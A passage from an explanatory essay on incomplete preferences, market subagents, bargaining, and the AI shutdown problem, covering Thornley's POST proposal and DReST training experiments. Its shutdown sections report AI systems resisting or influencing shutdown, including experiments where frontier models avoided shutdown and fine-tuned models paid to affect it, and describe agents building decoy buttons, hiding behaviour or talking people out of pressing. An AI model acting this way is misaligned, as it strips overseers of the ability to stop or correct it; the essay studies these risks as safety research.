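| Alice is richer | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | ⅔ of a pepper |
| Bob is richer | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1½ peppers |

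The prices come from the utility functions. For a small trade, the value of a mushroom in peppers is peppers ÷ (2 × mushrooms) for Alice and (2 × peppers) ÷ mushrooms for Bob. In the first row, these are 80/120 and 20/30. Both equal ⅔, so Alice and Bob have no reason to trade further.

An outsider now offers one mushroom for one pepper. If Alice is richer, both traders refuse, because a mushroom is worth less than a pepper to each of them. If Bob is richer, either would accept. If the outsider offers a pepper for a mushroom instead, the answers are reversed. The market has the same total holdings in both cases, so no utility function over those totals can explain its behaviour. (Soares's own figures mistakenly give each trader the proportions of peppers and mushrooms that would suit the other.)

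Still, the outsider can't pump this market for money. Neither trader accepts a trade that lowers their own utility, so no series of trades can return both to their original holdings minus a pepper. The market looks inconsistent because the totals leave out how wealth is spread among the traders. That distribution depends on the past, since a trader who once bet correctly on the harvest will be richer today. Wentworth calls such preferences path-dependent.

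At any moment, the market does maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The division in the first row maximises four times Alice's utility plus Bob's, and the division in the second maximises Alice's utility plus four times Bob's. A single agent would keep the same weights over time, while a market's weights change as its members gain and lose wealth.

### The veto committee

Wentworth generalised from markets to any system with incomplete preferences. For example, an agent might prefer any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and prefer pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone, but refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. We can model this agent as a committee of two, with one member who cares only about pepperoni and another who cares only about mushroom. Their utilities, written as a pair, are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom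 and (1, 1) for both toppings. Each member can veto any change that lowers their own utility.

If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee of this kind represents them. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members such a committee needs. The pizza agent's preferences have an order dimension of two, but an agent with infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

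The model also covers path dependence. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she came from Washington, but Boston to New York if she came from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", and does the same for Boston. The traveller can't move directly between the two versions of New York, so she never has to rank them, and her preferences over the enlarged set of states are consistent. Similarly, a market never chooses between two distributions of wealth, because its members won't spontaneously give their money to one another.

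Economists already had a similar representation. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences if the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than completeness, with a suitable version of continuity. As in Petersen's version, the agent ranks two lotteries only when every function in the set agrees. This is also a unanimity rule, but it describes only the agent's preferences. Wentworth's committee also has a rule for behaviour: it keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. The representation can therefore be right even if the committee is a poor model of how a capable agent acts.

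*Why Subagents?* dealt only with choices whose results are certain, and Wentworth described the extension to uncertainty as wide open. Economic theory already dealt with uncertainty, though it started from axioms and Wentworth wanted to start from the absence of exploitation. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for bets on uncertain events. The result is a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize can depend on which event occurs. To get a committee in which each member has one probability distribution and one fixed utility function, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that the ranking of prizes does not depend on events.

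The committee model does not determine what the pizza agent will choose if it has no pizza yet and must pick pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth accepted this, and said the choice would depend on details of the system that its preferences don't capture. The larger problem is that such a committee can miss out on gains, as Thornley showed with sweetened trades.

### Contracts between the members

Soares's first objection was that Wentworth had looked for preferences over the wrong things. A market might have no utility function over total peppers and mushrooms, yet have one over the ways of dividing them among its members. Wentworth answered that even then the market would turn down certain gains. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. Under the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first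 and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

Soares thought competent traders would not let this happen. They would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would end up one pepper ahead. They might not even need the side payment. If Alice and Bob know that a coin flip will decide which of them is offered $1 million at a cost of $1 to the other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Each then expects to gain about half a million dollars. Soares reports that this argument swayed Wentworth, who later developed the idea with Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

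Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob are the members of a pizza committee and have these utilities:

| Topping | Alice | Bob | 2 × Alice + Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Alice and Bob both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. They disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so the committee has two preference gaps. The committee has a 60% chance of receiving a mushroom pizza with an offer to swap it for anchovy, and a 40% chance of receiving an anchovy pizza with an offer to swap it for pepperoni. If the members use their vetoes, Alice blocks the first swap and Bob blocks the second, so they end up with mushroom 60% of the time and anchovy 40% of the time.

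Alice and Bob could sign a contract before they know which pizza they will get. Alice agrees to allow the first swap two times out of three, and Bob agrees always to allow the second. They now get mushroom 20% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 40%. Anchovy is as likely as before, but 40 percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. Alice's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and Bob's from 0.8 to 1.2.

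Once no further contract would benefit both members, the committee acts like a maximiser. If it can randomise, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set (the straight line between any two points stays inside it). If no change to a policy would help one member without hurting the other, its pair lies on the edge of this set, so the policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. The contract above maximises twice Alice's utility plus Bob's, which is the last column of the table. Mushroom and anchovy score equally on this sum, so the committee can randomise over the first swap. Pepperoni scores higher than both, so the committee always makes the second swap.

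Other contracts would also work. If the members always accepted both swaps, Alice would get 0.8 and Bob 1.6, which is better for both than using their vetoes. This contract maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities, and under those weights the committee strictly prefers anchovy to mushroom. So the argument implies that the members will settle on some utility function, but not which one. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights either, and choosing them is a problem for bargaining theory.

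### Whether the members would sign

The contract depends on enforcement. Suppose the committee receives the mushroom pizza, and the random draw requires Alice to accept anchovy. She is now certain to lose by keeping her word, since she would have been compensated only in a case that did not occur. The members are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the veto is defection. They can escape it if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, can bind themselves, or can inspect each other's reasoning closely enough to see that both will cooperate.

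Side payments may be easier to arrange between parts of a single computer program than between strangers in a market. In Soares's account, Wentworth points out that the pancreas and the thalamus, which both draw on the body's supply of energy, are not going to negotiate side payments. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. The veto committee is therefore useful for describing organisms and markets, even if it is a poor guide to very capable machines.

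Differences in belief can also prevent a contract. If Alice is 90% sure that the committee will receive mushroom, and Bob is 90% sure that it will receive anchovy, each expects to be the one who sacrifices, so no pair of acceptance probabilities for the two swaps will look like an improvement to both. If they disagree less, they may still sign a contract, but it will be partly a bet. It will give each member more weight in the cases they thought more likely than the other did, so the committee may not maximise one utility function under one set of probabilities.

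Some choices change what an agent values and can't be undone. A couple expecting a child may have no preference among the children they might have, but once their daughter is born, they would refuse any sum of money to have had a different child instead. A contract made before the birth could commit them to accepting the money, which would look to them then like a free gain. But few people would call it a mistake to refuse to sign. In the argument for contracts, the preference for what one already has is an obstacle to getting more, but for some goods that attachment is part of what the agent cares about.

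Sami Petersen objected that Wentworth and Lorell had assumed a short-sighted agent, since their committee considers only the next offer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that when the consequences of each choice are known, even a short-sighted agent need never be forced to accept a loss, though its preferences may allow it to. The contract argument also faces a dilemma. If the committee ignores later offers, it has no reason to negotiate about them. If it looks ahead, it can compare whole plans, see that both members prefer the contract's plan to refusing every offer, and adopt that plan while still having no preference between mushroom and anchovy. The Caprice rule similarly lets a single agent avoid bad trades without filling its preference gaps.

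The dilemma is a good reply to the claim that incomplete preferences must waste resources. It is less effective against a prediction about trained systems, because training could supply the foresight. If developers reward a system for its average results over many pizzas, training may favour the policy in the contract even if no part of the system plans beyond the next offer. The system would then pass up fewer gains and look more like a maximiser.

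There may also be no subagents to strike a bargain. A set of utility functions can describe an agent's preferences even if the agent has no separate parts with their own goals. An agent might have a gap in its preferences because it lacks information or hasn't finished thinking, and then there are no parties to bargain. Wentworth argued in 2019 that natural selection would tend to produce real subagents, because rearranging them yields new designs that still avoid cycles, while changes to most other designs would introduce cycles. That is a conjecture about evolution, and the representation theorem doesn't support it.

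Contracts of this kind threaten any plan that relies on preference gaps to make an AI system safe, including Thornley's shutdown proposal. If being shut down takes the place of anchovy in the pizza example, the system could keep the overall probability of shutdown fixed while changing the circumstances in which it happens, to get more of what it prefers the rest of the time. A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* explains that this would still be bad, because people want to choose when to press the button, and the system would cause presses they did not want and prevent ones they did.

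### The search for a representative agent

Wentworth wrote in 2019 that economists call markets' lack of a utility function the "nonexistence of a representative agent". A representative agent is an imaginary consumer whose choices stand for those of a whole population. Clement (2009) explains in *We Beg to Differ* that macroeconomists long relied on such agents, in effect treating everyone as average. This was useful for some purposes but hid questions about distribution, and faster computers have since let economists model people who differ from one another.

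Ryan Kidd and a co-author searched the economics literature for a theorem that agent foundations could use to derive what a market's members must be like, assuming only that the market is coherent in some sense. If very few kinds of members could form a coherent market, most groups of agents would not behave like one agent. Kidd and the co-author concentrated on two results.

The older result is due to the economist W. M. Gorman, in papers from 1953 and 1961. Let D_i(p, y_i) be what person i buys at prices p with income y_i. Gorman asked when total demand depends only on total income, so that

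Σ D_i(p, y_i) = D(p, Σ y_i).

This requires that moving a dollar from one person to another never changes what the group buys. At any given prices, each person's purchases must rise in a straight line with income, and the slope must be the same for everyone. Alice and Bob fail this condition in the pepper market because Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third. Moving $3 from Alice to Bob therefore reduces the market's spending on peppers by $1.

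Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when an agent can inherit the structure of the preferences of the population it represents. Write V(x; a) for the utility that someone with tastes a gets from a bundle of goods x, and let λ_i be the share of the population with tastes a_i. They require some tastes a for which

V(Σ λ_i x_i; a) = Σ λ_i V(x_i; a_i),

so that the representative's utility from the average bundle equals the population's average utility. This forces V to have the form c · x + h(a). In other words, everyone must value each good at the same fixed rate c, and tastes can only add a constant. A tenth pepper would be worth as much as the first, and Alice and Bob could not disagree about how many peppers a mushroom is worth.

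Both results show that representative agents are rare, but Kidd and his co-author found neither very meaningful for their purpose, because each theorem assumes a particular form for the representative's utility function and the two reviewers wanted to assume only coherence. The theorems don't rule out a utility function that depends on how goods are divided among the members, such as the one Soares had in mind. An economics doctoral student told them that most papers on the subject aim to measure welfare or simplify models. One of the reviewers later commented that Wentworth's version of nonexistence was an original result that was not too difficult to show informally, but that nobody had properly written it down. A bounty for papers proving it had found none.

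The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, from the early 1970s, is closer to Wentworth's original claim. A market's excess demand is how much of each good its members together want to buy or sell at given prices. According to the theorem, some group of ordinary utility-maximising consumers, no more numerous than the goods, can produce any continuous rule for excess demand in which purchases and sales have equal value and only relative prices matter, as long as prices stay away from zero. Such a rule might have the market choose X over Y at one set of prices and Y over X at another, even though it could afford either one each time. No single maximiser with strict preferences between X and Y would do that. So a market need not have a utility function over its total holdings, even if nobody's initial holdings ever change.

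But the theorem can't settle the dispute over contracts. It describes how separate consumers respond to prices, and Soares argued that capable agents would make agreements that change those responses. It also shows only that badly behaved markets are possible, not how common they are.

Wentworth suspected that the members of a market are more like markets than like agents, and economists have theorems about groups whose members have incomplete preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) builds on work from 2013 and 2015 by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, in which a set of utility functions represents each member's preferences. The 2026 paper characterises ways of combining these preferences that respect forms of unanimous agreement the earlier rules could miss. These theorems show how a group can form a joint preference if it wants to respect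 its members' agreement, but not whether a market or a machine made of such parts will do so.

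## Incomplete preferences and the shutdown problem

Economists usually drop completeness because people seem to violate it, or because a theorem holds without it. Elliott Thornley wants engineers to deliberately build agents that violate it. An agent that cares how long it keeps running has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, and an agent with complete preferences will nearly always care. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have a preference gap between shorter and longer runs.

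### Why an agent would interfere with the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Interference costs nothing and changes only these chances. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

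- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes it finds equally good.
- It does not care about interference in itself, only about what follows.

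He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it to be pressed if it prefers to shut down. In the example, an agent that prefers to stay on raises its chance of doing so from 50% to 90%. The proof does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and the theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down.

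But an agent with complete preferences will rarely be in that position. Imagine an agent built to discover facts, which may have a short or long life and discovers between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them. By transitivity, it then prefers a long life with three facts to a short life with three, and a short life with three to a long life with one. So it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, at most six leave the agent without a preference. In the other 30 or more, it wants people to press the button or wants them not to.

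In practice, interference takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. Thornley shows that this deterrent is unreliable if the agent is patient. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If it expects to shut down tonight but could spend the whole day preventing this, it will give up today's 50 facts for tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would give up even more, and an agent with no patience would be nearly useless.

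Engineers could instead try to train agents to be averse to interfering with shutdown, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, hide its bad behaviour or talk people out of pressing. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity. Another approach, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utilities so that it never cares whether people press the button, but this also has problems. Thornley later developed the idea of giving up completeness.

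### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an agent's life, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, but it has preferences between many pairs of the same length. A fact-finder that satisfied POST would prefer five facts to four in a short life, but would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs above. These are gaps rather than indifference, because adding facts to one side never creates a preference.

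Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When an agent that satisfies POST can choose how long to run, it therefore picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would sometimes resist. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world never chooses a length outright. Whatever it does, it might shut down soon or much later, so it chooses between lotteries over the same set of lengths. He expects it to satisfy a further condition in these choices, called Neutrality, which says that it never accepts a loss merely to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, if option X is at least as good as option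 Y given every possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X.

An example from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. An AI system is summarising a legal case and can spend some of its time writing a script that will probably keep it running longer:

| | Score if it shuts down early | Score if it shuts down late | Expected score |
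|---|---|---|---|
| Do not write the script | 3 (65% chance) | 9 (35% chance) | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 (25% chance) | 7 (75% chance) | 5.5 |

A system that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral system does not, because the script makes the summary worse no matter when shutdown happens.

POST implies Neutrality only with extra assumptions. The main one is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if you have no preference among the prizes in a raffle, you won't bribe the organiser to improve your chance of winning a particular one. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it should not give anything up to make the long run more likely.

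Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for a short run and another for a long one, as with most investments. Thornley adds further conditions, under which the agent prefers X to Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l, and both sums are over the possible lengths. In the example, not writing the script scores 3 + 9 = 12, and writing it scores 1 + 7 = 8. The probabilities of the lengths have dropped out, so the agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. It can still make long-term investments. It can also rank any two lotteries over the same lengths, so it has few gaps in the choices it actually faces. The gaps matter because training the agent to have them is supposed to make it ignore the probability of shutdown later.

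An agent that sticks to a plan can keep its preference gaps without being exploited by money pumps, but Neutrality still leaves a loophole like the one in the contract argument. The agent could arrange in advance to keep running mainly when its prospects turn out to be good, which would raise its average score over long runs without lowering it over short ones. Thornley accepts that neutral agents might do this but expects it to cause little trouble in practice, partly because the agent would need a way to bind itself or another agent to the arrangement.

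### Training an agent to vary its length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) proposed a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same game many times and earns less for choosing a trajectory length it has already chosen often. It can't remember earlier rounds, so it can vary its choices only by randomising.

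The game takes place in a gridworld, a small maze of square cells in which the agent collects coins until it shuts down. Entering one of the cells presses a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns the agent a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, which often give access to more valuable coins.

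Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long run, and λ is 0.9. If the agent takes the best coin, c/m is 1 for either length, so it earns 1 in the first round. In the second round, it earns 0.9^½ ≈ 0.95 if it repeats the length and 0.9^−½ ≈ 1.05 if it changes. An agent that picks the same length in both rounds earns 1.95 in total, while one that picks at random earns 2.00 on average. An agent with a memory could earn 2.05 by always switching, and would never learn to randomise. The penalty grows with repetition, so an agent that chose the same length in 32 successive rounds would earn only about 0.2 in the last.

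The researchers measure how evenly an agent randomises with a Neutrality score,

−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A separate Usefulness score measures what share of the available coin value the agent collects, given the length of its run. If the agent randomises evenly but collects the coin worth 2 even in long runs, its Usefulness is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises expected DReST reward over a series of two or more rounds gets the highest possible score on both measures.

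### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents in a single gridworld, using a method that learns a separate table entry for each situation. This left open whether agents could learn a general habit that would carry over to new mazes. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds of up to five cells by five and tested them on 200 others with different layouts. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. The averages over five training runs were:

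| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents randomised fairly evenly and collected a larger share of the available coins in unfamiliar mazes than the ordinary agents did. The ordinary agents did better in the mazes they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept the DReST agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

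### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the gridworlds, and in April 2026 reported a Neutrality score of 0.966. They later found that the order of the listed options had partly driven some of their language-model results. A model that favours certain positions in a list can appear to choose at random when the order changes.

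In October 2026, a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced these results with experiments on four larger models. In response to each training prompt, a model chooses when it will shut down and how well it will do a task. For example, it might produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 if it shuts down after 50,000 timesteps, or 9 or 7 if it shuts down after 100,000. Ideally, it would choose at random between the 5 and the 9. On new kinds of task, the DReST models had Neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 for models trained on an ordinary reward. Even perfectly random choice would average about 0.90 under the paper's method of estimating the score. The DReST models almost always chose the better work for a given length.

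A harder test was whether training on these choices would make the models neutral when shutdown was uncertain, as in the legal summary example. The researchers gave them 500 such prompts, and then another 300 in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score only slightly. A perfectly neutral model would never pay to influence shutdown. The models did so in these shares of their answers:

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
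|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

With DReST, every model paid to influence shutdown less often, though on the main test they all still did so about two-thirds of the time or more. General randomness does not seem to explain the reduction, because it could push a model's choices towards 50% but not below it, and Qwen and Granite fell below 50% on the small-gain test. When influencing shutdown improved the work for at least one length and never made it worse, the DReST models still did it at least 95% of the time.

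The models were more willing to give something up when they stood to gain more. This looks more like a weakened preference for long runs than a true gap in their preferences, which would not depend on the size of the gain. The tests measure only which option a model picks from a written list. The researchers plan to try DReST on agents that operate computers, where shutdown would be an event in the task and not just a line in the prompt.

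### Whether the problem justifies the cost

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that Thornley's theorem does not show that it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. A system might prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when people ask, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone but will drop it when told to. Thorstad argues that an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and that a system that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying them. To get from the theorem to catastrophe, he says, one must also assume that the system is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, which is a much greater fault than failing to do everything people want.

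Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm.

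This is a fair objection to using the theorem to argue that catastrophe is likely, but it does not refute the theorem. Under Thornley's assumptions, a system that prefers to shut down after a request would try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thornley counts this as a failure, while Thorstad thinks it may be desirable if the system's actions would lead to catastrophe. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* presents POST as a failsafe in case a system does not learn to care about what people want. Thorstad's argument affects how often anyone would need such a failsafe, not whether it would work.

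His other objection is that POST makes agents perform worse. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent learns to collect 100, while a perfectly neutral one chooses at random and averages 51. Yet both can have a perfect Usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

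Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their Usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. They argue that agents in the real world will rarely choose a length outright, and that those satisfying Neutrality can still pursue goals well, but they have yet to test this. Some loss is unavoidable, because a neutral system gives up gains it could make only by influencing when it shuts down. In the legal summary example, it accepts an expected score of 5.1 when it could have had 5.5. People can recover some of this loss by keeping a useful system running themselves. Recklessness is harder to prevent, since a neutral system may take a profitable risk even if this makes people likely to shut it down. Thornley replies that people can then retrain it to dislike the risk, because it will not have resisted them.

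### Giving shutdown absolute priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that the human's preferences may also need to be modeled as incomplete. It studies assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from the human's choices. Suppose Alice cannot compare two chatbot answers but has to say which is better. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. If the robot assumes that her preferences are complete, she will look irrational, which can weaken its reason to defer to her, as in the off-switch game. The robot therefore needs a model in which she can find options incomparable. Developers often collect preference data for language models by forcing people to pick an answer, which hides these cases.

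For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues drop a different assumption, that utilities are Archimedean, which means that no value is infinitely larger than another. Under that assumption, a large enough gain on the task can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction, however bad disobedience is. They instead use lexicographic utilities, a non-Archimedean kind in which some differences are too large for any gain of another kind to outweigh. These rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If we write each option as a pair, with obedience first and task performance second, (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000).

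The robot also has to prefer to shut down when the human tells it to and to keep working otherwise. If it always preferred being on or always preferred being off, it would have the reason to interfere that Thornley identified. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot with these conditional preferences can in theory be both useful and willing to shut down, though they note that this pattern is hard to learn from preference data.

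Lexicographic preferences can be complete, so this approach doesn't need Thornley's preferential gaps. But they violate continuity, so a robot that could always make disobedience slightly less likely would keep doing so, however badly this affected its task. Absolute priority would make the robot's aversion to interference strong enough, but that is only one of the problems Thornley saw in training such an aversion. The robot might still fail to recognise that building a decoy button counts as disobedience.

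## Bargaining and coalitions inside an agent

Bargaining theory offers ways to choose the weights that the committee's contracts left open. Some researchers go further and conclude from it that a coalition of capable agents should not maximise a weighted sum at all.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the cake

If a group of expected-utility maximisers is itself one, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, Harsanyi's theorem gives weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery L,

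U(L) = w₁u₁(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L) + c,

where uᵢ(L) is member i's expected utility and U(L) is the group's. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The proof is short. If each member's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the group is indifferent between them, so the group's expected utility depends only on the members'. The expected utility of a coin flip between two lotteries is the average of their expected utilities, both for each member and for the group. The function from the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

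Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks this form is too rigid. In his example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, with utility proportional to the amount, and they want to build one agent to act for both. If Alice's weight is w and her share is x, the agent maximises wx + (1 − w)(1 − x). It gives the whole cake to Alice if w is above ½ and to Bob if w is below ½. At exactly ½ it is indifferent between all divisions, so the smallest incentive could make it give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might like the agent to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

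A commenter replied that people with such utilities would be happy with this agent. Suppose the agent has $60 to spend. Half the time a cake costs $5 for Alice and $6 for Bob, and the other half the prices are reversed. If Alice and Bob split the money, each gets 5.5 cakes on average. If the agent weights their utilities equally, it spends everything on whoever is cheaper to supply, and each gets 12 cakes half the time, or 6 on average. The commenter added that if each extra slice is worth less than the one before, a weighted sum will often divide the cake anyway.

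Ngo agreed but replied that the arrangement is fragile, because Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about costs, and whoever learns that they will get no cake has a reason to abandon the deal. His complaint is therefore mainly that the theorem doesn't address whether the members will tell the truth and keep their word.

### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given, so all members agree on them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when they disagree. He wanted to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to rival nations than racing to build one. Such nations may well disagree about how the world works.

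This example adapts one in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), replacing the colour of a cake with the weather. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake tomorrow. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the weather, but Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it is dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

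A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do this. If Alice's weight is between ⅓ and ⅔, the robot halves the cake whatever the weather. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Ties do not help, because the robot is then choosing between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob (at ⅓) or to Alice (at ⅔).

To be Pareto efficient, the robot must choose each action to maximise

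w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B].

Here w_A and w_B are starting weights, and P_A(o) is the probability that Alice originally gave to everything the robot has observed, given its actions. E_A[u_A] is Alice's expected utility under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. If the starting weights are equal and it rains, the robot weights Alice and Bob 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If Alice and Bob each repeated their forecasts every day, a second day of rain would move the ratio to 81 to 1, and a dry day after that would bring it back to 9 to 1.

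The robot doesn't turn every disagreement into an all-or-nothing bet. If Alice thought the chance of rain was 0.6 and Bob thought it was 0.4, the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, so the robot would halve the cake.

The formula resembles Bayesian updating because the weighted sum that Alice and Bob's robot should maximise is also the expected utility of a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. The world works either as Alice believes, in which case the agent has Alice's utility function, or as Bob believes, in which case it has Bob's. The agent's initial probabilities for these worlds are w_A and w_B, and each observation shifts its probability towards the world where that observation was more likely. When Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal, so the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

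This result is proved, but under demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking that disagreement into account. They must also leave the robot alone once it is running, even if one of them has lost almost all influence over it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract helps only if the parties will uphold it after the bets are settled.

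### Nash bargaining and geometric rationality

Critch's result still leaves the starting weights open. Nash's bargaining solution determines them from the utilities d_A and d_B that the parties would get without a deal. It selects the outcome that maximises

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B).

This is the only rule that meets four conditions. It is Pareto efficient, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. Rescaling either party's utilities does not affect the choice, and neither does removing options they would not have chosen. If Alice and Bob get no cake without a deal, they maximise x(1 − x), where x is Alice's share, and each take half. If Alice could get a quarter of the cake on her own, they maximise (x − ¼)(1 − x), which gives her five-eighths.

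*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other methods that maximise a geometric average, including the Kelly rule for deciding how much to bet. The ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, but their geometric average is √(1 × 4) = 2. For a group, Garrabrant first calculates each member's expected utility, which is an ordinary average over what might happen, and then takes the geometric average across members. If any member's expected utility is zero, the group's score is also zero, so maximising the score never leaves a member with zero when every member could get more than that.

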